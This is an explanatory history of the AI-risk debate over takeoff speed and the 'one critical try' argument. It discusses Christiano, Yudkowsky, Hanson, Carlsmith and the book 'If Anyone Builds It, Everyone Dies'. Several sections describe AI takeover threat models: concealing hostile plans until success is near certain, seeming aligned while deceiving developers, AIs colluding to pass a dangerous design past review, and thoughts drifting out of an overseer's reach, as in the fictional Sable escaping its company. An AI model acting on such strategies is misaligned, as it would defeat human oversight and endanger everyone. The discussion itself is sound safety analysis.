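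Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording led readers to think no robot armies would seize control, when any effective army by then would consist of robots. Dylan Matthews, writing about the post for *Vox*, had described Part I as a story of human irrelevance and had taken "influence" to mean influence over other people. Christiano agreed that "influence" probably gave the wrong idea, since he meant it to include control of the military. But he didn't want to emphasize robot armies, because he thought AIs would probably find an easier way to win before they could defeat a united humanity in open war, and because readers might wrongly conclude that unity was the solution.

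Christiano did not expect robot armies early in Part I. He thought developers could probably build AIs that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had once explained how such an AI could tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he expected most failures to be near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent obvious violence for some time.

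Christiano conceded that Part I was "misleading" about timing. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of explosive technological change, so Part I might be brief. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow on the order of a year after things went wrong. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to collect its energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. Part I is therefore slow mainly by comparison with foom, and institutions would have far less time to respond than its language suggests.

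Shulman doubted that the world would stay in such an intermediate state. If AIs were fairly well aligned, people would use them to align the next ones better and undo most of the damage. If people had lost the ability to reverse course, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a mixed result only if several powers were closely balanced. For instance, AIs might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AIs and robot army.

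### Why tell a "business as usual" story

Wei Dai complained that the two stories left out too much. AI-powered propaganda might make everyone effectively insane, or groups of people might settle space and build terrible utopias. AI-run companies might merge so easily that one AI came to control a country's whole economy and then used it to overpower the world. Wei Dai also thought the old picture of a sudden takeover was still plausible if a lot of spare computing power was available when the last piece of general AI was developed. Wei Dai worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the other risks.

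Christiano answered that propaganda and bad utopias were separate problems from intent alignment, and that the merging companies and the sudden jump would make his own scenarios worse. He wanted to describe failure under "business as usual" so that readers could tell whether someone doubted that there was any risk or only doubted an aggravating factor, such as fast takeoff, war or people being "asleep at the wheel".

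This is an early explicit reason for arguing that a slow takeoff would also lead to catastrophe, and it doesn't require giving up the argument about a fast one. If a fast takeoff is at least as dangerous as a slow one, the total risk is at least P(C|S), the probability of catastrophe given a slow takeoff. A convincing account of catastrophe under slow takeoff therefore establishes a minimum for the total risk, however likely a fast takeoff is.

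The minimum may be low, though. Christiano thought failure was less likely than success overall and that faster progress made these problems worse. His own figure for P(C|S) must therefore have been below one half, so the claim here is the more modest one that a slow takeoff carries a serious risk.

He also came close to a case split. He wrote in *What failure looks like* that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the familiar picture of a single AI, because AI would not have spread widely before the crisis. He thought the basic problems would be essentially the same but would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. On this view, a failure of intent alignment leads to disaster at either speed. But he was describing what would follow if alignment failed, and he did not say how likely that was at each speed.

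### Hanson's objection from the economics of agents

Hanson was sceptical of the new story as well as the old one. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he wrote that he had heard many people say they were less worried about foom but had "new worries just as serious", and he gave Christiano's post as an example. His account is useful contemporary evidence for the suspicion that slow-takeoff arguments replaced a fading fear of foom. That suspicion may fit other people Hanson had met, but it fits Christiano poorly, since he had published his worry about automated firms in 2014 and wrote that none of the concerns in the 2019 post were new.

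Hanson's objection came from economics, where a person who hires help is called the principal and the person hired is the agent. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn more than would otherwise be needed to get the job done. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that more capable AIs would collect such large rents, and serve people so badly, that people would end up far worse off than before. He thought it more plausible that the losses would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

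Suppose a landowner's steward produces 100 a year and keeps 10 as rent. If a cleverer steward produces 200 and keeps 20, the landowner's income rises from 90 to 180. The landowner would be worse off only if the new steward kept more than 110, over half of the total.

Researchers had found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off. In his view, the burden of proof was on anyone who thought AI was radically different. Even if the problem turned out to be severe, he thought it was too early to work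 on it without knowing the details of powerful AI.

Two of the factors Hanson mentioned could apply strongly to AIs. People may be unable to follow what an advanced AI is doing, and copies of the same AI may coordinate very easily. So the research he relied on gives some reason to expect trouble, even if intelligence alone is harmless.

Christiano replied in the comments that the standard models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that if the principal is much less capable than the agent, the effect is similar to that of missing information. He also changed the example of the child monarch so that the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to hand more and more decisions to advisers whose work the child can't understand.

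Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's own ability and effort. He said some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent without predicting huge rents, and he asked Christiano for a concrete model that did predict them. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two such papers. That is too few to settle what would happen if the gap were as large as the one between people and advanced AI.

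Christiano's main reply to Carlier and Davidson was that his story doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AIs richer as a group, and the danger would come later, when they used their wealth to shape the future or to fight people for it. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Carlier and Davidson accepted the point. If an employee buys a gun with their wages and later shoots their employer, the employer's loss isn't an agency rent. The theory remains useful for more ordinary problems, and Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents together with the law of agency.

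Even modest rents could give AIs a large share of new savings. If AIs keep a tenth of all income and save all of it, while people save a fifth of the rest, AIs contribute 10 of every 28 units saved, or more than a third. This assumes that AIs can keep what they earn, which would be difficult for an AI that its owner switches off after each task.

The answer makes Part I easier to believe but less obviously a catastrophe. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that people would be getting richer only "for a while". In the clarified version, people stay richer unless there is a conflict, but they lose their share of influence over the future. That still counts as a catastrophe if the term includes a permanent loss of human control. But Hanson had argued elsewhere that people could retire comfortably among far more capable machines, as long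 as the machines respected people's property. Christiano cared about the share of influence itself, and he thought property rights were insecure, especially in space.

Economic models of agency usually assume that a court will enforce contracts. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion depends on this assumption, and offered real child monarchs as counterexamples. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to Richard III, who was supposed to be his protector. These cases show that agents can ruin a principal when nobody can punish them, but not that a large gap in ability makes this more likely, because advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. A better test would compare how often child and adult rulers lost power.

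## The 2021 exchanges on takeoff speed

By 2021, Christiano had described how a slow takeoff could go wrong, and Yudkowsky still expected a fast one. They argued about it directly that autumn, in a series of written chats that MIRI hosted and published almost unedited. Yudkowsky took part in all of the chats that bear most on takeoff:

| Dates in 2021 | Talking with Yudkowsky | Main question |
|---|---|---|
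| 5–12 September | Richard Ngo | How hard is it to align an AI strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one? |
| 14–15 September | Paul Christiano | Does Christiano's 2018 case for slow takeoff hold up? |
| 18–20 September | Jaan Tallinn, Nate Soares | What stages would an AI go through before turning on people? |
| 20–24 September | Christiano, Ajeya Cotra | What does each view predict, and would early prototypes matter much? |
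| 21–22 September | Carl Shulman | How far can one trust trends, and what will AI do to the economy? |
| 4 October | Ngo | How much science could AI do without general intelligence? |
| 19 October–27 November | Christiano | What will AI do in the next few years? |

Tallinn, a programmer, helped found Skype. Cotra had estimated when powerful AI would arrive by comparing the computation it might need with that of biological brains. The chat between Shulman and Yudkowsky (2021) followed up on the one with Christiano and Cotra.

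### Ordinary growth until the end

Christiano's essay had described a fast takeoff as growth that leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%. In a discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky told Christiano that this misrepresented his view. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. At 5% a year, output doubles about every 14 years, so on that forecast the four-year doubling in Christiano's economic test would never happen.

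Yudkowsky thought weaker AI would barely affect growth because most of what intelligence could add to the economy is blocked or can't be used. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. Rich countries could grow much faster if they let people build houses and cross borders, but they forbid both, and he expected them to treat AI builders the same way. A car that can handle 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing on existing roads. It might be worth a lot in a new city where every car was automated, but nobody was building such cities.

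Yudkowsky told Tallinn that even a popular AI product might not speed up growth. Someone who sold synthetic gemstones in the Middle Ages might have made a fortune without making the economy more productive. By contrast, a cheaper way of making iron would have led to better tools, more food and then more ironworkers. He expected AI firms to sell the equivalent of gemstones, such as artificial companions, because regulators would be less likely to block such products. He thought the world might end before a firm making robot bricklayers won its first contract.

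This explains why growth might stay flat, but Yudkowsky had separate arguments for why the end would be sudden. He denied that a technology with 95% of the parts must have even 10% of the effect. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions had appeared a year before it. He also argued that a small gain in ability can completely change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but once it is certain it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to wait. The second argument is better because it works even if AI improves smoothly.

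Ngo suggested that people would do whatever AI couldn't yet do, so the combined output of people and AI should rise smoothly, with fewer sudden thresholds. He thought human culture had brought such a sharp change because people had no other intelligent species to learn from. In an October discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that something similar was part of his own explanation for flat growth. Firms, he said, would add one AI skill to a mostly human business, take the profit and attempt nothing more ambitious. Soares, the moderator, thought the two disagreed about how useful AI without deep understanding would become before dangerous things happened.

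### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought some governments would block automation but that the whole world was unlikely to. He expected growth to come from factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment. He thought housing and healthcare, Yudkowsky's usual examples, would change slowly whichever view was right and had little effect on those industries. Cotra added that large gains could come from work that customers never see, such as chip design and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips, and no regulator had stopped it.

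This is a strong reply, and Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. In his second discussion with Christiano, he said that if AI sped up every stage of making chips, the speedup would be a bigger part of an explosion than he usually imagined. Overall growth could still look ordinary, though, even while the industry that matters most to AI was exploding. If chip production is 2.5% of world output and quadruples, total output rises by only 7.5%.

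Christiano also based his argument partly on competition. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected trillions before the end. DeepMind had leapt ahead at Go because few people had seriously tried to build Go programs. In a field where many firms have spent heavily, the easy gains are gone, and a small team can't jump far past everyone else.

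Yudkowsky answered that investment often narrowly misses the approach that works. He gave the examples of the vast sums going into transport when the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane, and the many companies investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, its Go program. He thought Christiano's forecast depended on a world without valuable secrets, where nobody could spend $1 billion on the right path to powerful AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He didn't rule out such a world, but he wanted to know how anyone could be confident that we live in one.

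Christiano's best argument was that AI should be expected to take over AI research when it became about as fast as human researchers, before it could double its abilities in ten seconds. If AI's output doubles every year while humans do the research, the next doublings after AI takes over might take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Those intervals add up to one year, so even this smooth acceleration would end very quickly. Christiano thought a version with no earlier effect on the physical economy was the most extreme fast takeoff that was plausible, but he considered it unlikely.

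Cotra noticed that the two forecasts overlapped. Yudkowsky had said that going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours or a couple of years, and a couple of years was roughly what Christiano expected. They agreed that an AI able to take off in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but disagreed about how much earlier it would come.

Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to take off might halve each year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would exist about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would already have taken off. Yudkowsky didn't believe in such a curve. He thought that AIs below some threshold could never take off alone, and that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, would fail even with a billion times longer to think. In his view, the first AI to cross the threshold could already be very fast.

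Christiano and Yudkowsky also read the history of technology differently. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, rockets and solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane as another example of a jump. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that by then many people were working on them. He added that even the atomic bomb came from a country that made about 35% of the world's munitions.

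Go was the one case they examined in detail. Programs had improved at a fairly steady rate from 1980 to 2015. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five or six years ahead of that trend, then recalculated and settled on about ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger. Yudkowsky suspected that people had searched for a measure that made the past look smooth, but Christiano pointed out that his graph dated from 2014. Christiano's theory allows large jumps in neglected fields, as Go was. The jump would have been much stronger evidence against his theory in a field already full of well-funded competitors.

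### Looking for a bet

Yudkowsky had written that people who believed arguments like Christiano's kept getting "caught flatfooted" by progress in AI. Christiano replied that anyone who says this should be able to predict something in advance, and offered to bet on almost any topic Yudkowsky chose.

One proposed bet was on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before an AI catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine without an unusual political change. Such growth would settle the bet in Christiano's favor immediately, but Yudkowsky could win only once the world was ending.

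Codex, an OpenAI program that writes computer code, seemed more promising. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then perhaps double its income every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might have been willing to bet against Christiano's forecast, but he had no specific forecast of his own.

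Christiano then offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of an ordinary high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky predicted that, in general, AIs would pass through the human range faster and faster, as they had done more quickly in Go than in chess. Christiano also expected such transitions to take years rather than decades, so this prediction didn't clearly distinguish their views either.

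Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but didn't know which. He hadn't predicted AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol, for example, and had accepted the 20% chance that professional-style forecasters gave it. Cotra suggested counting the breaks across a set of trends, which could work even if nobody named a trend in advance. If one person gives each of ten independent trends a 10% chance of breaking upwards and another gives each a 30% chance, three or more breaks would be about nine times as likely on the second view.

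Yudkowsky and Christiano made more progress by listing signs that would favour one view over the other. They called the worlds their views described the "Eliezerverse" and the "Paulverse". Yudkowsky said that a car company preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mines and chips, would be a clear sign of the Paulverse. Spending over $50 billion on a single advanced AI project would be a weaker sign. He thought spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Someone who had given Christiano's view a one in five chance should then raise it to about five in six on seeing such spending.

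Christiano found it harder to name signs for the other side. He suggested AI that looked very capable but added little economic value, an AI industry that stayed small, and sudden breaks in how performance improves as models get bigger.

Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed their discussion that autumn. On 19 October, Yudkowsky reported "an iota of evidence" in Christiano's favor. Two weeks later, he thought the reported results of EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games, would, if true, falsify Christiano's view of current AI.

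These tests help estimate P(F) and P(S), the chances of fast and slow takeoff in the formula for total risk, but they provide little evidence about whether a slow takeoff would be safe. Christiano could have won every bet without changing P(C|S), the chance that a slow takeoff ends in catastrophe.

### Slow-motion doom

Tallinn joined on 18 September with written notes on Yudkowsky's earlier conversations. He compared general intelligence to a pit that an AI falls into once it gets close enough. He and Yudkowsky then divided the process into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, AI improves through ordinary research and more computing power. In the fall past the edge, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

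Yudkowsky thought the slide could last months or even a couple of years, but that the fall wouldn't take years. He allowed that strange, partly capable AIs might affect the world for an extended period first. He said the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo had lost one game to Lee Sedol, since a program that leapt straight past the human range would have won every game.

Tallinn gave "nontrivial probability" to what he called slow-motion doom. He thought an AI taking over the world might act like AlphaGo, which picks the move most likely to win even if another would win sooner. The AI might first send something towards the most distant galaxies it could reach and deal with the Solar System later.

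Yudkowsky objected that any people a superintelligence left alive might build a rival AI, and that it could kill them with very little effort. But he accepted that an AI would care more about winning than about speed. He thought it would hide every hostile act while its chance of success rose from 90% to 99% and on to 99.9999%, then kill everyone at the same moment so that nobody had time to respond. People would notice nothing until the last few seconds. The doom would be slow only in the sense that humanity might "spend a week already doomed" without knowing it.

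The AI in this story waits as long as the extra certainty is worth more than what it loses by delaying. Waiting puts a minute fraction of all galaxies out of its reach, but a rival AI is a much more serious danger. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of success today and would have a 99.9% chance in a week. If nothing else changes, it should wait. If there is also a 2% chance that somebody switches on an unbeatable rival during that week, waiting lowers its chance to about 97.9%, so it should strike now. Yudkowsky agreed that an approaching rival would make the AI act sooner.

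So the patient version works best for an AI that is already far ahead. In a gradual takeoff with several firms a few months apart, a new rival could appear at any time. The AI might then have to act while its chances of success were still poor, as in Sotala's scenarios, and people would be more likely to survive the attempt.

Yudkowsky also gave better than even odds that an AI would realize it could gain by taking over before it realized that it should conceal this. In between, its operators could see it plotting. The signs of plotting would then disappear, either because the operators had trained them away or because the AI had learned to hide them, and he expected the operators to conclude that they had fixed the problem. Tallinn agreed that once an AI was hiding successfully, Yudkowsky's prediction had come true for practical purposes. He wanted to know more about the moment when the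 hiding started.

That moment matters for the slow case because a slower takeoff gives people more time to catch an AI that hasn't yet learned to hide. Yudkowsky doubted that they would use the time well. He noted that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and that American institutions had changed very little in response. This is decent evidence about governments but weaker evidence about engineers who have just caught their own AI planning to take over, since they could at least switch it off.

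Slow-motion doom resembles Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In both, AIs behave well for a long time and the catastrophe then comes quickly. But Christiano's AIs gain power openly, through useful work, and turn on people during a crisis. Yudkowsky's AI doesn't need customers or a crisis, because its power comes from technology it develops in secret. A country that refused to let AI run its army and power stations would be better protected against Christiano's scenario, but hardly any better protected against Yudkowsky's.

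For the same reason, Yudkowsky's version is a poor argument about slow takeoff. Years may pass before the AI strikes, but if the economy is still growing at 5% a year when it does, weaker AI hasn't transformed the world. In his story, a single system suddenly takes over after a long quiet period, and to do that it must still get far ahead of everyone else.

### One worry and two forecasts

In their discussion with Cotra on 21 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to saying how takeoff speed affects the danger. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano worried more about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said he did, and his first reason was alignment, which he called "unrelated to takeoff speed". He argued that killing everyone with an engineered disease would take competent and deliberate malice, while creating powerful competitors with different goals could happen by default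 unless people made a deliberate effort to avoid it.

Yudkowsky traced much of the danger to AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Christiano replied that the danger was almost independent of takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff makes preparing in advance more useful. He also thought it fairly likely, perhaps 50%, that he would be alarmed by the state of alignment near the end. In a later comment, he wrote that he was predicting smooth progress in performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".

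Christiano expected a slow takeoff and thought speed made little difference to the basic danger. Yudkowsky expected a fast one and thought speed mattered a great deal, so it is surprising that he also said people would die in a slow takeoff.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's 2018 essay, Yudkowsky said at least twice that a slow takeoff would also end in catastrophe. In one scenario, somebody uses a fairly crude AI on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians to open borders and allow more building. World output doubles in four years, as Christiano predicted, and then somebody builds a more general AI that ends the world. "EVERYONE STILL DIES", Yudkowsky wrote. The scenario adds a slow period before the catastrophe he already predicted, but it doesn't show that the slow period itself is dangerous. Bostrom had done much the same in 2014, when he imagined a world of brain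 emulations that later goes through a second, faster transition.

Yudkowsky described the other scenario the day after the first exchange. In it, AI advances through a great many small innovations. Many firms invest about $10 million at a time, all of them know which direction to go in, and nobody gets far ahead. He thought everyone would still die. This is as close as he came in these exchanges to arguing that catastrophe follows from both fast and slow takeoff. His position had clearly changed since 2008, when he said he would make new plans if a hard takeoff proved impossible.

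But he said little about why. He expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" even in that world, and said he might discuss them when the conversation resumed. His comments on the essay from the day before contain at least part of an argument. Operators who notice warning signs might stop and try to align their AI, but he expected them to fail, and if they held back, somebody else would go ahead.

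That argument requires alignment to remain unsolved throughout the gradual period and at least one developer to be reckless, but it doesn't require a sudden jump. The second condition becomes easier to meet as the number of developers grows. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without a solution, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The first condition is much harder to establish, because a gradual period gives researchers weaker systems to practise on. Christiano made this objection in 2022, arguing that people could learn a lot before the first critical try.

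In 2021, Yudkowsky claimed that catastrophe follows whether takeoff is fast or slow, but he argued for the fast case at length and mostly asserted the slow one. Christiano thought the danger was nearly the same at any speed, so he didn't divide his position into fast and slow cases. Both feared misaligned AI, but they disagreed about how it would arrive.

Yudkowsky's view of a fast takeoff and Christiano's view of a slow one can't simply be combined into a compromise estimate. Someone might assign a 95% risk to a fast takeoff and 30% to a slow one, and give fast takeoff the one in three chance that Christiano reportedly gave it, for a total risk of about 52%. But Christiano had not endorsed a figure like the first, and Yudkowsky would have thought the second far too low. Both figures also depend on alignment being hard, so if it turned out to be easy, both would fall.

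## The argument that humanity gets one critical try, 2022–2025

In 2021, Yudkowsky said that everyone would die in a slow takeoff too, but he gave little argument for it. He published a fuller argument on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. *AGI Ruin* argues that if an AI that could kill everyone turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. The AI's makers therefore have to align it using what they learned from weaker AIs, and the alignment has to hold once the AI is strong enough to kill everyone. The argument does not mention how quickly AI reaches that point.

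Yudkowsky wrote that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on this first critical try. His rough examples of AIs dangerous enough for this to apply were one that could use the Internet to get molecular machines built, as in his 2008 scenario, and one that could break into enough computers to build an AI smarter than itself.

He expected that people could solve alignment in a hundred years if they could go back in time after every disaster and try again. He also set a low bar for success, and would accept a powerful, useful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

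One careful developer can't solve the problem by choosing not to build an AI that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. Somebody would then have to align an AI strong enough to stop the other developers, unless progress in chips and algorithms halted worldwide. This part of the argument is about politics, and a slow takeoff might make such a halt easier to arrange.

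### Why alignment might not hold

People get some difficult things right the first time, so having only one try isn't enough reason to expect failure. Yudkowsky expects failure mainly because of how AIs are trained. Developers correct an AI by letting it act and marking what it did wrong, but they can't do this with acts that would kill them. They therefore have to train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous, and what it learns then has to carry over to conditions it has never met.

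Some problems may also appear too late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deceives its makers by appearing more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems that superintelligence poses, researchers will meet about half of them only after AIs have started to mislead them. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to guess what those problems are, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that still work on a much more capable AI.

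The AI's own situation also changes, which makes Bostrom's treacherous turn possible. A commenter on *The Problem* compared this to a satellite with a switch for test mode and launch mode. Each mode runs different code, and the engineers can only test the satellite in test mode.

This is the best of the reasons, because it would apply after a takeoff of any length. But it applies only to an AI that would like to take over. An AI that acquired decent goals while it was weak has no obvious reason to behave differently once it is strong. The shift from weak to strong makes misalignment hard to detect in time without making it more likely.

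Yudkowsky also expected sudden gains in ability, but he made that a separate point, item 15 of the list. He thought a sharp gain would make many problems appear at about the same time. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for having children. People invented contraception only during a late and very rapid burst of technology, when much else was changing too. Without a sharp gain, problems might arrive one or two at a time, and researchers would have a better chance of dealing with them. A sudden jump would therefore make failure more likely, but the critical-try argument doesn't depend on one.

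### One try, with practice

Christiano replied two weeks later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky often conflated having only one critical try with being unable to learn from experiments and failures before it. Christiano agreed there is only one critical try but expected people to learn a lot beforehand.

In fairness, Yudkowsky had written that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. He doubted that it would be enough. So the disagreement is about how likely the lessons are to carry over, and some invented numbers show how much depends on that. Suppose that failure on the critical try is 10% likely if earlier lessons carry over and 90% likely if they don't. If c is the chance that they carry over, then

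P(failure) = 0.1c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.8c

Failure is 82% likely if c is 10% and 26% likely if c is 80%. In both cases there is exactly one critical try, and failing it is equally final.

Takeoff speed can affect c even though it doesn't appear in the argument. A slow takeoff gives researchers more time with weaker AIs, and if progress is also continuous, the last AI they can safely study will be much like the first dangerous one. If this raises c from 10% to 80%, it lowers the risk by 56 percentage points. If c stays at 10% however long takeoff lasts, speed makes no difference. Anyone who says that speed doesn't matter therefore has to defend the claim that a slower takeoff wouldn't change c.

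Christiano had several reasons to think c could be high. Developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so its alignment never has to hold through one enormous jump in capability. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures. He also expected AIs to become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous.

In response to the argument about the order in which problems appear, he said that if people fail to solve deception, they die and the later problems make no difference. If they solve it, they can study those problems too. This answer works well if people can tell whether they have solved deception, but less well if a partial solution merely teaches AIs to deceive more skilfully. Yudkowsky had warned that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts the detector misses.

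Christiano still thought AIs might seize power abruptly, and he saw a real chance that AI would go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognizable within months. He also worried that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He concluded that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

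That distinction also matters for c, because a lesson can't carry over if nobody applies it. Suppose researchers have an 80% chance of learning what they need, but the company that builds the first dangerous AI has only a 50% chance of using it. Then c is 40%, and failure is 58% likely. A slow takeoff raises the chance that researchers learn what they need more reliably than it raises the chance that the company uses it.

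### Whether a slow takeoff has a critical try

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asked whether there has to be a critical try at all. He also pointed out that having only one try isn't frightening by itself. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker couldn't learn from being poisoned, but the water is almost certainly fine. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after learning enough from safer missions. The worry about AI is that safer cases may not teach people enough, which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

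He defined the critical try as the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and distinguished several ways they could have one:

| What the AIs are able to do | What has to happen for people to lose |
|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries |
| A group of AIs could take over by coordinating | The whole group coordinates and tries |
| A group could disempower people without coordinating, if its members all sought power within a short period | They all do so within that period |
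| A group could do the same over a long period | They all do so, and people fail to correct the early cases in time |

In a slow takeoff, it is quite possible that no single AI could ever take over alone, and Carlsmith thought people should aim for that. But he expected that defending against very capable AIs would eventually require other very capable AIs. If so, AIs as a group would eventually have enough power to take over, even if no single one did. He also thought that a war or natural disaster might tempt many of them to try this at once, as in Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

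A slow takeoff probably has a critical threshold too, but more has to go wrong after AIs cross it for catastrophe to follow. People might be able to stop slightly superhuman AIs from coordinating, for example by limiting how they communicate, but Carlsmith doubted that this would work on highly superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky had already argued in his list that sufficiently advanced AIs could make deals that people can't take part in. For example, if people ask an AI that wants paperclips to check the designs of an AI that wants staples, the two could agree to let a dangerous design through and divide the universe between them.

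### The book and its story

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguished between "before", when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. The book compares crossing this gap to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on Earth but can do much less to fix after launch.

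The book's online supplement gives a more everyday example. Somebody wants to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of the country, and first tests him by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job, so the test is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers might try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it has a real opportunity to take over, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works.

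The book also tells a story about a company called Galvanic and its new AI, Sable. Engineers have found a way to make an AI more capable by running many copies of its thinking in parallel. They set Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out that it wants new skills, finds a way to alter itself during training and escapes from the company's control. Within months it takes over the world.

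### Whether the book needs a sudden jump

In her review of the book, Collier objected that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend fast takeoff even though their certainty depends on it. She argued that if progress is continuous, people will get more than one try at alignment.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't need the intelligence explosion of the 2008 debate. Sable can't improve itself very much, and the story contains no intelligence explosion until after Sable controls the planet. Harms said that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to make that point. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that they could have told the story with thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to strike.

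Harms was puzzled by the idea that gradual progress gives people more than one try. He imagined that astronomers had recently found an asteroid heading for Earth. People already have spacecraft and know a lot about using them, but they would still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

In the comments, Collier agreed that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme, but made a narrower objection. She wrote that the story depends on a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and those before it, because Sable wakes up overnight with the ability and desire to escape and take over the world.

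One commenter disputed Collier's reading, pointing out that earlier AIs in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had built the system that lets Sable think in something other than human language. The commenter also argued that real training runs often combine several large advances, citing the tool use, new kind of reasoning training, and large amounts of AI-written training data that OpenAI added between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier answered that no earlier AI in the story could deliberately change itself during training, and that Sable's thoughts turn into a language its overseers can't read.

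Collier is right that the story contains a jump, although a smaller one than an intelligence explosion. A gradual version could still end the same way. Another commenter imagined a humourless overseer that checks an AI's thoughts for signs of trouble. If the AI starts to use sarcasm, its words will look the same but mean something else, and the overseer may miss the change. An ordinary update could cause this without making the AI much more capable.

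Shlegeris (2025), by then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, offered some support from the sceptical side in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thought a real company would increase the amount of parallel thinking gradually, but that things would probably still go badly if the company was as careless as he expected.

In her stronger objection, Collier doubted that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, since that also takes information, equipment and time. The biologists she had asked were very sceptical that anyone could design the kind of biological weapon described in stories of AI takeover without many slow experiments. She expected AIs to pass through a wide range of ability in which they are better than human experts but still unable to defeat everyone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, including people working with other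 AIs.

If that range is wide, people could practise on superhuman AIs before any AI could win, which should raise c. Near-certain failure would then be much harder to argue for, although the line would still exist. Harms eventually agreed that the book does not show that people are certain to die if they build superintelligence. He wrote that predictions are hard and that nobody knows what state alignment research will be in when someone first builds it.

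### Raising a dragon slowly

In the comments on *The Problem*, Yudkowsky gave his most direct argument that humanity gets only one critical try even if takeoff is gradual. He asked readers to imagine raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn down their city. They can gain plenty of experience while it is small, but once it is strong enough to defeat the army, whatever they learned from the young dragon has to work on the grown one at the first attempt. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to mature, and also if there are a hundred dragons with different owners who each think theirs is loyal.

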